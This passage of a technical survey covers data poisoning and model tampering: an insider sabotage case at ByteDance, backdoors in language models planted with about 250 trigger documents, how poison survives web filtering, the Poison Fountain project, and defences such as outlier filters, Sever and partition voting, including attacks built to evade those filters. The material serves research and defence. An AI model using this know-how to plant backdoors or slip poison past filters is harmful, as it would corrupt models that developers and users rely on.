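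ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. The company said that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and of 8,000 affected graphics processors were "seriously exaggerated", and that its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected.

ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), roughly a ninth of the rumoured damage. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. It said the target was a research project within its commercial technology team. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as the company's infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard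 to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that its large models were unaffected.

The South China Morning Post reported that a Beijing court accepted the case and that the company also asked for a public apology. The outcome is unconfirmed. In December 2024, a paper the former intern co-wrote won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Xu, 2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*).

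If the allegations are true, this attack used one of RAND's four routes, an insider with ordinary access to a project. Nobody has published what the altered code did, so it's unclear whether the training runs diverged, stalled or just produced bad models. The dates suggest that the interference lasted for weeks before the company acted, but not when the company first noticed it.

### Does an intruder have any use for poison?

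For an intruder who can overwrite a model, doing so has several advantages over poisoning its training data. Overwriting takes effect at once, can reduce any model to chance accuracy, and doesn't require guessing how the victim will train. Poisoning 3% of the training data leaves most deep networks fairly accurate.

A developer who has kept a clean copy of the model can undo the attack by restoring it. MITRE describes a manipulated model as a persistent change, but the change lasts only as long as people keep using the altered file. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) restored the original weights before each new flip. Recovery takes longer in practice, because the developer has to make sure that the copy is good and that the intruder has gone. RAND counts the disruption from replacing and rechecking models among the main harms of an attack.

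Poisoning the data does longer-lasting damage than overwriting a finished model, because it also spoils the next training run. If a model takes 30 days to train, overwriting the finished file might delay the developer by a day, while poisoning the data could waste 30 days on every run until someone finds the poison.

| What the intruder changes | How long the damage lasts | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
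| Parameters in a running machine's memory | Until the machine reloads the model | Reloading |
| Stored parameters or architecture | Until someone replaces the file | A clean copy |
| Training code or settings | Through every new training run | Correct code, then retraining |
| Training data | Through every run that uses the data | Clean data, then retraining |

Like poisoned data, altered training code survives retraining, but code is usually easier to check. Developers tend to record every change to it, and a training program is much shorter than a dataset with millions of examples. A dataset that grows every day may not have a clean version to compare against.

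MITRE's *Poison Training Data* notes that attackers may also poison data after gaining access to a system. An intruder who controls the data store might be able to alter every image in a training set, which an outsider can rarely do. This matters most for planted cues, which lose most of their effect if even a tenth of the training images are clean.

Retraining may not undo parameter tampering if the attacker can still change the parameters. Abumandour and colleagues kept training six networks for 50 epochs while an attack flipped up to four bits in each epoch. Accuracy fell to chance level in every run for four of the networks, and from over 94% to averages of 16.4% and 24.6% for the other two.

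Poison is therefore of little use to an intruder who wants to cause a short outage, or who can return whenever the developer restores the model. It is more useful to one who expects to lose access and wants the damage to continue. That intruder would have to make the poison hard to find, which usually means using less of it and doing less damage.

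## Whether bad text can ruin a large language model

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison one without breaking into anything. Experiments support the claim that a few hundred documents can plant a fault that appears only after a certain phrase. News reports often merge this with the claim that bad text can make a model worse for everyone, but such general damage seems to take vastly more text.

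### What 250 documents can do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

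To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations (e raised to the power of the average loss per token). An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity after the trigger by more than 200. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

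A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so only gibberish ever follows it. In the earlier example with 100 copies of one input, this corresponds to a flip rate of 100%. Adding clean text doesn't change that, because none of it contains the trigger. For the largest model, the poison was only about one token in 620,000, so it had very little influence on what the model learned about ordinary text.

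Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants the fault to stay hidden, so an attack that made the model worse at everything would have counted as a failure. Their attack therefore isn't evidence of general damage. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Without it, the model kept writing in English, even after a similar-looking phrase. When they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), the model scored about as well on standard tests as one without the backdoor.

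An attacker can't use a common word as the trigger, either. If "the" made up 4% of 260 billion tokens, the model would train on about 10 billion examples of ordinary text following it, and 250 poisoned documents would have little effect.

It's also unclear whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, because Souly and colleagues didn't test this. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

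Some press coverage leaves out the trigger. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* says the research showed that "only a few malicious documents are required to degrade model quality". Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, writes that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a model. That wording is closer to the finding, but it could still mean either claim.

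A small amount of false text can also do harm without a trigger if it concentrates on one subject. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) describes a study that replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation, which made the resulting models more likely to spread harmful errors. Such an attack affects anyone who asks about medicine, but it is closer to targeted poisoning than to an availability attack.

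### How damage to ordinary text grows

Halder and colleagues studied general damage directly. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison, trained matching models on clean text, and compared the two on clean validation text:

damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The poison was either random characters or French translations of English documents. The damage roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share of the mixture, λ:

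damage ≈ C · λ^a

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks when the attacker has less poison:

| Exponent a | Effect on the damage of using 100 times less poison |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times smaller |
| 1 | 100 times smaller |
| 2 | 10,000 times smaller |

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose a model is a single number w, the loss on clean data is ½w², and the loss on poison is ½(w − 1)². If a fraction λ of the training data is poison, training ends at w = λ, where the clean loss is ½λ². This loss is 0.005 with 10% poison and 0.00005 with 1%. Halder and colleagues proved that the same pattern generally holds when the losses are smooth enough and training on clean data ends at a well-defined minimum.

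The exponents in their experiments weren't whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail. Their explanation relies on rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. Limiting the influence of such examples during training can also limit the influence of poison, but the model loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is.

They worked this out exactly for a type of linear regression in which each example carries information about only one parameter. The chance that a clean example is larger than t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. Training clips everything above a threshold τ. Leaving out constants, the damage depends on how much data there is:

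- When the number of examples per parameter is fixed, most parameters get no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort the one it hits. The damage is τ^(−q) + λτ², and with the best threshold it is proportional to λ^(q/(q+2)).
- When every parameter has plenty of data, the poison is spread thinly over all of them. The damage is (τ^(−(q−1)) + λτ)², and with the best threshold it is proportional to λ^(2−2/q).

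For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so a tiny amount of poison does much more harm when data is scarce. (This reverses when q is below about 1.24.)

Simulations of the regression matched these formulas. For language models, Halder and colleagues only hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has an effect like the threshold, because the model learns some patterns very slowly. In their language models, both a and C changed during training, and both were higher in larger models at the end of the planned training. A higher C means more damage from large amounts of poison, while a higher a means that the damage falls faster as the amount shrinks. Larger models might therefore be less sensitive to tiny amounts of poison, but they warn that the law may not hold at such small amounts.

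The experiments may also understate the damage that poison without a trigger could do. Every poisoned example was a chat in which the gibberish or French followed a fixed trigger, so a model could learn to respond that way mostly when the trigger was present.

### Random noise in the training data

Noise without a trigger can also do little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the mixture, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. A 1% rise would, for example, take the loss from 3.00 to 3.03 and perplexity from 20.1 to 20.7.

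The models also did about as well on other tasks. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's features, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

Ru and colleagues argue that noise does little harm because it looks nothing like real text. A wrong label conflicts with the correct label for the same input, but random tokens almost never begin the same way as a real sentence. The model can therefore learn to predict noise without getting much worse at predicting real text, just as it can learn both English and French.

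Loss alone is an incomplete measure of harm, though. Noise drawn from a narrow part of the vocabulary raised the loss less than noise drawn from all of it, but accuracy with the linear classifier fell to 69.8%. Accuracy did not fall when the classifier was a small neural network, so this is weak evidence of harm.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues showed that a more disruptive kind of noise can make training diverge. They inserted random tokens between the words of real documents, interrupting the text that the model was supposed to learn. Noise made from only five different tokens was the most destabilising, and the choice of tokens made little difference.

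None of 20 runs of a 540-million-parameter model diverged when this noise made up 30% of the tokens, but all 20 diverged at 70%. Models with more layers diverged much more easily. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Even in runs that didn't diverge, more noise led to a higher loss on clean text.

Transformers decide which earlier tokens to use by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. In the unstable runs, these comparisons produced very large values. Changing the architecture to normalise the queries and keys before comparing them prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even with 70% noise.

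An attacker would find it hard to supply that much noise. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 5% is 750 billion tokens, about 1.8 million times as many as in the 250-document attack. Much of it would also have to get past developers' junk filters.

### From a web page to a training set

A published web page has to pass through several steps before it enters a training set. First, a crawler has to find and download it. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of crawling the web themselves. Software then extracts the main text and removes menus and other clutter. Filters remove pages in the wrong language, pages with too many symbols or repeated phrases, and near-copies of other pages. Often a small classifier also scores each page for quality, and the developer keeps only pages above a certain score.

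Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would survive if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They call their method HALFLIFE. It multiplies the chances of getting through each stage, which they measured using pages from Common Crawl and the filters for an open training set called Dolma 3:

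| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Removing duplicates made no further difference. At this rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

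They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But most crawled pages never reach the training set, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, an attacker who commented on every such page could reach about 2.4% of the final documents.

Even then, the poison would make up only about 0.09% of the training text, assuming the study's average comment length of 37.5 words and a typical page of 1,000 words. That is far below the 5% or more in the noise experiments. Comment sections are therefore a plausible way to plant a backdoor but a poor way to make a whole model useless.

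Gibberish may also disappear before training. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages, and in the researchers' tests the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false claims. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed in making a model repeat a falsehood than in filling its training data with nonsense.

Graf and colleagues trained models on data containing simulated comments that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. At 0.1% of training tokens, these comments raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning, the model chose it 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The researchers didn't measure whether comments could lower a model's general quality. They also didn't post the comments on real sites, where spam protection might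 have blocked many of them.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners an endless supply of faulty code and text to serve to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are involved, some of them employees of major American AI companies, and that the project drew on the October 2025 backdoor research. That research doesn't support the project's aim very well, because faulty code with no trigger is a different attack.

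Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the service for *Anti-AI in the Wild* and checked a sample by hand. They found errors in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. The errors included broken logic, invented facts and calls to functions that don't exist.

They then ran the material through four public filtering pipelines, none of which removed text because it was wrong. The code pipeline kept 93.6% of the poisoned samples and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The three text pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the poisoned samples. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

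Poisoned text that could pass the filters can do harm only if it reaches them. In Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found only 14 pages of Poison Fountain output, all from the project's own site. The code pipeline takes its data from code repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to a repository. Commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters, so these figures don't rule out a larger effect on their data.

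No published study appears to have measured how Poison Fountain's output affects a trained model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train one. The noise experiments are a poor guide, because plausible code with a mistake in it looks much more like real code than random tokens do. Such code is closer to a wrong label, so on common tasks the correct examples should outweigh it, and widespread damage would require an enormous amount of poison. But some rarely discussed subjects could be vulnerable, such as an obscure programming library, where poisoned examples might outnumber the few genuine ones.

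Landymore notes that it isn't clear how many sites will take part or whether companies can filter out the material. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *Poison Fountain* argued that many recent improvements came from reinforcement learning and better use of finished models, and that poisoned web text doesn't affect either. This is partly right, since training that rewards code for passing tests should discourage broken code. But reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model, which poison could still affect.

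People can also poison the data without believing it will work. In the project's Reddit community, 39.5% of threads contained a claim that the poison was effective and 16.3% contained scepticism. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* discusses the risk of collateral damage. If the poison made a model only slightly worse, the company would probably keep selling it, and its users would get the faulty code.

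### False text that a search assistant finds

Another Reddit community, r/poison, describes itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and AI scrapers. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the community gained 46,000 followers within months, and misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to show the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

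That isn't good evidence that anybody poisoned a model's training data. A search assistant looks up web pages when a user asks a question, adds their text to the prompt and writes an answer from it. If a page is false, the answer may be too, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an entirely false web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with the journalist in first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. They almost certainly found the page through search, rather than through training data as the title suggests, because developers don't collect new data, retrain a large model and release it in a day.

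Removing a false page from the search results can correct the model's next answer, but a falsehood in the parameters may remain until the developer retrains the model. To find out where a false claim came from, the developer can ask the same question with search switched off. If the model still repeats the claim, and the claim wasn't in the prompt, the model probably learned it during training.

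## Defences that clean the data or limit its influence

Developers who don't fully trust their training data can remove suspect examples before training, give those examples less influence during training, or arrange training so that a few examples can change only a few of the model's answers. These defences stop many simple attacks, but several have failed against attackers who planned for them.

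### Testing each example on trusted data

Data sanitisation means finding and removing suspect examples before training. The most direct way is to test whether an example harms the model. Nelson and colleagues, who designed the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact that does this. The developer trains one filter on a small sample of mail and a second on the same sample plus one new email, then compares the two on trusted emails. If the new email lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, the developer rejects it.

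The sample has to be small for one email to make a visible difference. Suppose a word appears in one of ten legitimate emails and in none of ten spam emails, so its spam score is 0. Adding one dictionary email raises the score to 0.48. In the earlier example with 5,000 emails of each kind, one dictionary email would raise the score only from 0.09 to 0.11.

The method is well suited to detecting the dictionary attack because each attack email changes tens of thousands of scores at once. Poisoned examples that do harm only in combination are harder to catch. When a classifier takes a vote among the three nearest neighbours, a single wrong label can't change any answer if all the other labels are right. Each poisoned example therefore passes when the developer tests it alone, but two of them close together can outvote the third neighbour.

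The defence also needs an extra training run for every example, which is quick for a filter that counts words but impractical for a deep network with a million training images.

### Removing outliers

Looking for examples that are unlike the rest takes much less computation. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies two filters that do this for data with two classes. Both use the centre of each class, which is the average of its inputs. The sphere filter removes every example that lies too far from the centre of its own class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres, because differences in other directions matter less for telling the classes apart.

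They also calculated a limit on the damage from any poison that passes the filters. For any model, take this sum, where ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data:

average loss on the clean data + ε · (highest loss of any example the filters accept)

Training minimizes the total loss, so the trained model's total can't be higher than any other model's. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any acceptable example. With ε = 30%, its total loss is at most 0.03 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.09, so the trained model's total is also at most 0.09. The loss on the poison is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed 0.09 either. A support vector machine's loss is at least 1 on every example it gets wrong, so the trained model gets at most 9% of the clean examples wrong.

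The calculation assumes that the model does about as well on test data as on clean training data, and that the filters don't remove important clean examples. It also needs a convex loss, so it doesn't cover deep networks. Developers have to run it on clean data, so they can use it to compare filters in advance, but it gives no guarantee for a model trained on suspect data.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the filters on images of the digits 1 and 7 and on photographs of dogs and fish. The results depended heavily on how the developer found the class centres:

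| Data | Error without poison | Error with 30% poison, true centres known | Error with 30% poison, centres computed from the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

Poison can get past a filter by moving the centre from which the filter measures distance. Suppose each input is a single number, the 100 clean examples of one class have their centre at 0, and the filter removes anything more than 8 away from the centre. The attacker adds 30 examples at 10. The filter removes them all if the developer knows the true centre. But if the developer estimates the centre by averaging all 130 examples, it moves to 2.3, the poison is only 7.7 away, and the filter accepts it. Three poisoned examples would move the centre only to 0.3, and the filter would still remove them. Similarly, in the experiments, the image datasets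 remained safe with up to 5% poison, even when the centres were computed from the poisoned data.

Knowing the true centres doesn't always help. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 12% to 23% even though the developer knew the centres. Each review was a list of counts for 89,527 words, most of which have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. This gave the attacker many ways to change an example without moving it suspiciously far from its centre.

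### Poison that passes for normal data

A year later, the same three researchers designed poison to get past filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of examples in each class. None of the older attacks they tried could get past them. Their own attacks put the poison in a few tight clusters and kept it within the limits that the filters allow:

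| Filter | Removes examples that | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | lie far from their class centre | It stays within the allowed distance |
| Slab | lie far from the centre along the line between the classes | It stays within the allowed distance |
| Nearest neighbours | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | It comes in groups of at least five |
| Main patterns | don't fit the directions in which most of the data varies | A large enough cluster becomes one of those directions |
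| Loss | a model trained on all the data fits badly | It agrees with the bad model that training produces |

Attackers can cluster their poisoned examples without weakening an attack on simple classifiers. Koh and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression or a support vector machine with two classes, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned examples can produce the same model with copies of just two, one for each class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and have a simple shape. A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

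To get past the loss filter, the attacker first picks a bad model and then chooses poison that this model fits well. If training ends near the bad model, the poison has a low loss and looks normal. Without this step, one version of the attack raised the error rate on the Enron emails, a standard spam dataset, from 3% to only 10%. With it, the same kind of attack raised the error rate to 24%. That is only slightly better than having no spam filter, which would give an error rate of about 30% because roughly 30% of the emails are spam. The poison amounted to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails. On the IMDB reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

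Images were harder to attack. On all ten MNIST digits, 3% poison raised the error rate from 7.5% to 13.7%. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and how the developer would train the model. When the developer used a different loss function or went through the data only once, the attack still got past the other four filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage.

Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which limits how much any one example can change the model. In attacks against the sphere filter, however, a stronger penalty generally made the poisoned model worse. A more restricted model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well.

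*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, recommends combining several kinds of filter with robust training, though it acknowledges that most training-time defences do little against backdoor poison that looks statistically normal. Combining filters makes the attacker's job harder, but Koh and colleagues had already produced poison that got past each of five filters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe targeted poison for language models that survived 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. An availability attack would have to change far more of a model's behaviour than this targeted attack did, because it is meant to ruin the whole model.

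### Dropping the examples that fit worst

Trimmed-loss training excludes suspected poison during training instead of finding it in advance. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a simple version. The developer trains a model on all the data, keeps the fixed share of examples that have the lowest loss, trains again on those, and repeats.

In the earlier example, 100 copies of one input have 70 correct labels and 30 wrong ones. The model outputs 0.7, so each correct label has a loss of 0.36 and each wrong one has a loss of 1.20. If the developer keeps only the 70% of copies with the lowest loss, this removes all the wrong labels, and further training can bring the loss close to zero. If the developer keeps 80%, ten wrong labels remain and the model's output settles at 0.875.

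Trimming assumes that a model fits poisoned data worse than clean data. This is reasonable for scattered wrong labels, which networks take a long time to memorise. But a network learns planted cues so easily that it fits the altered images better than the clean ones, so trimming a mixed dataset would probably remove clean images first. The assumption is also wrong for the low-loss poison that Koh and colleagues designed.

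### Scoring examples by their gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look at how each example pulls on the model instead of how well the model fits it. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
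4. Score each example by the square of how far its gradient extends in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain and repeat.

As in gradient cancelling, the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel once training has converged. If the poison is 3% of the clean data, its average gradient must be about 33 times as long as the clean data's and point the opposite way. The poisoned examples' gradients therefore have to point in similar directions.

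Measuring only the length of each gradient may not reveal this. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the entries of each clean gradient are random numbers with a typical size of 1. Each clean gradient then has a length of about 100. Poisoned gradients can also have a length of 100 but all point in one direction, where clean gradients typically extend by only about 1. With 3% poison, the variance of the gradients is about 300 times as large in that direction as in any other, so Sever finds that direction and gives the poison very high scores.

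Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this defence works if the clean gradients don't vary too much in any direction. Let σ be their largest standard deviation in any direction, and λ the poisoned share of the data. With at least 90% probability, training ends at a point where the length of the true gradient is at most a constant times σ · √λ, however many parameters the model has. If the loss is convex, this means the model is close to the best one, but a deep network could have a small gradient and still be a poor model.

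Real data doesn't always meet the condition. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that even without poison, gradients often vary a lot in a few directions, and an attacker can hide poisoned examples in that variation.

Against the attacks from Koh and colleagues on the Enron emails, Sever's worst error rate was 7.3% with 1% poison, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% without poison. With 3% poison, it rose to 13.5%. In 6 of 48 attacks, some poisoned emails had a gradient of zero after the first round because the model classified them as the attacker intended. They stood out only after Sever had removed other poison. A third round of removal brought the error rate to 7.4% or less for all six attacks.

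A poor filter can be worse than none. On two datasets where the task was to predict a number, most of the other defences did more harm than good because they removed mostly clean examples, which gave the remaining poison more influence.

Lu and colleagues later tested Sever against gradient cancelling on MNIST. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with and without clipping the poison to the range of normal pixel values:

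| Model and amount of poison (ε) | No defence | Sever | Clipped poison, no defence | Clipped poison, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3% | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression, 10% | 63.8 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Small convolutional network, 3% | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Small convolutional network, 10% | 20.1 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 11.3 |

Sever helped in every case, but it prevented a large part of the damage only with 3% poison whose pixel values were not clipped to the valid range. For logistic regression, forcing the attacker to use valid pixel values helped slightly more than Sever at 3% poison and far more at 10%. Checking pixel values takes almost no computation.

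### Many small models and a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated amount of poison can't change a given prediction, or can't push the error rate past a given bound. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes the best-known one for deep networks. The developer divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote on every input.

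A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. Adding or deleting an example therefore affects one part, one model and at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on a picture, with 70 votes for "cat" and 30 for "dog". Each added or deleted training example can move at most one vote from cat to dog. After 19 such changes, "cat" still wins by at least 51 votes to 49. A 20th could produce a tie, which "cat" wins only if it comes before "dog" in the developer's numbering of the classes. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part of the training data. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same only for up to nine altered examples.

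The proof holds for any poison at all, including poison computed by someone who knows everything about the defence. The price is that each model sees very little data:

| Data and type of poison | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes that half the test images are certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, added or deleted images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, added or deleted images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
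| CIFAR-10, added or deleted images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, added or deleted images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time, but the vote is right 93.4% of the time. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from a few images. A standard network trained on all of it gets about 95% right, and splitting the data into 50 parts lowers accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points. That drop is larger than the one Engstrom and colleagues' attack caused with 2.5% poison, but the split makes at least half the test images safe against nine added training images, or 0.018% of the training set.

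The results are much better if the attacker can only flip labels. The images are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned without labels from the whole collection, and each model uses only the labels in its own part of the collection.

These guarantees are conservative for availability attacks because they allow the attacker to choose different poison for every test image, whereas an availability attacker has to damage most answers with the same poison. On MNIST, they ensure that accuracy stays at or above 50% whichever 509 images the attacker adds (0.85% of the training set).

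Lu and colleagues tested the defence against gradient cancelling with 0.8% poison. With the data split into 1,200 parts, the attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 4.7 points instead of 8.3. The defended model got about 87% of the digits right, compared with 84% for the undefended one. For the small convolutional network, the defence reduced the damage from 2.8 to 1.7 points, but splitting the data had already lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Under attack, the defended network therefore did worse than the undefended one, getting about 94% of the digits right compared with about 96%.

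Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same vote. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) cut the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several models. One poisoned example can then affect several votes, but out of a proportionally larger total. Some of those models may already have voted for the wrong class, so controlling them helps the attacker less. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of test images with a guarantee by up to 3.9 percentage points without lowering clean accuracy. However, if each piece goes to four models, the developer has to train four times as many models.

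*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. If 45 models predict "cat", 35 predict "dog" and 20 predict something else, "cat" leads by 10 votes. If 15 of those 20 score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the run-off 60 to 40, a lead of 20. The guarantee also has to allow for poison that changes which two classes reach the run-off.

Better voting may not improve these defences much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, that would be on the order of 50. If the conjecture is true, dividing the data among models that vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.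 The main way to improve the defence would then be to find models that can learn from fewer examples.

A vote among a few models gives very little protection. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested Deep Partition Aggregation with five parts, among other defences, against targeted poisoning of malware detectors. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average in one setting, and none of the defences reliably stopped it. This result doesn't contradict the proof, because even a unanimous vote of five models is guaranteed to withstand only two added examples.

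### Limits on what a defence can do

Some damage is unavoidable when honest data is diverse. Suppose 100 people each send a number, ten of the people are malicious, and the developer wants the average of the honest people's numbers. Eighty people send 0, ten send 1 and ten send −1. The honest average is −1/9 if the malicious people sent 1, and +1/9 if they sent −1. The developer sees the same data in both cases, so any answer could be wrong by at least 1/9. Farhadkhani and colleagues derived this limit for shared training.

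*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues that large models are especially vulnerable because they learn from users who differ greatly. Its theorems are about estimating averages, though, and don't show that every model trained on diverse data becomes useless.

Simple filters can also fail at smaller poisoned shares when the model is larger. In the example with 10,000 parameters, a poisoned gradient of normal length could extend 100 times as far in one direction as a typical clean gradient. Poisoning 1% of the data is then enough to shift the average gradient by as much as clean gradients normally vary in that direction. With 100 million parameters, 0.01% is enough. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, simple outlier removal generally fails beyond a poisoned share of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. This limit doesn't apply to every defence, since Sever's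 guarantee doesn't depend on d in this way.

Measuring exactly how vulnerable a dataset is can also take too much computation. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, looked for the smallest number of label flips that would change one chosen prediction. They proved that finding this number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their method instead finds upper and lower bounds on the number.

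### Guarantees for ordinary training

Recent work tries to certify a single model, without dividing the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers both attackers who can make limited changes to the data and those who can insert anything. The general idea is to track every value that the parameters could have reached under any permitted attack.

For example, suppose each batch has 100 gradients, the training code clips each one to between −1 and 1, and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker can change the average by at most 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, one step can leave the parameter at most 0.002 from where it would have been without the attack. After 1,000 steps, it could be 2 away, before counting how the other gradients change in response. If every parameter value the attacker could produce gives the same prediction, the attacker cannot change that prediction. The range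 of possible values tends to widen as training goes on, so a long run may leave the developer with no useful guarantee.

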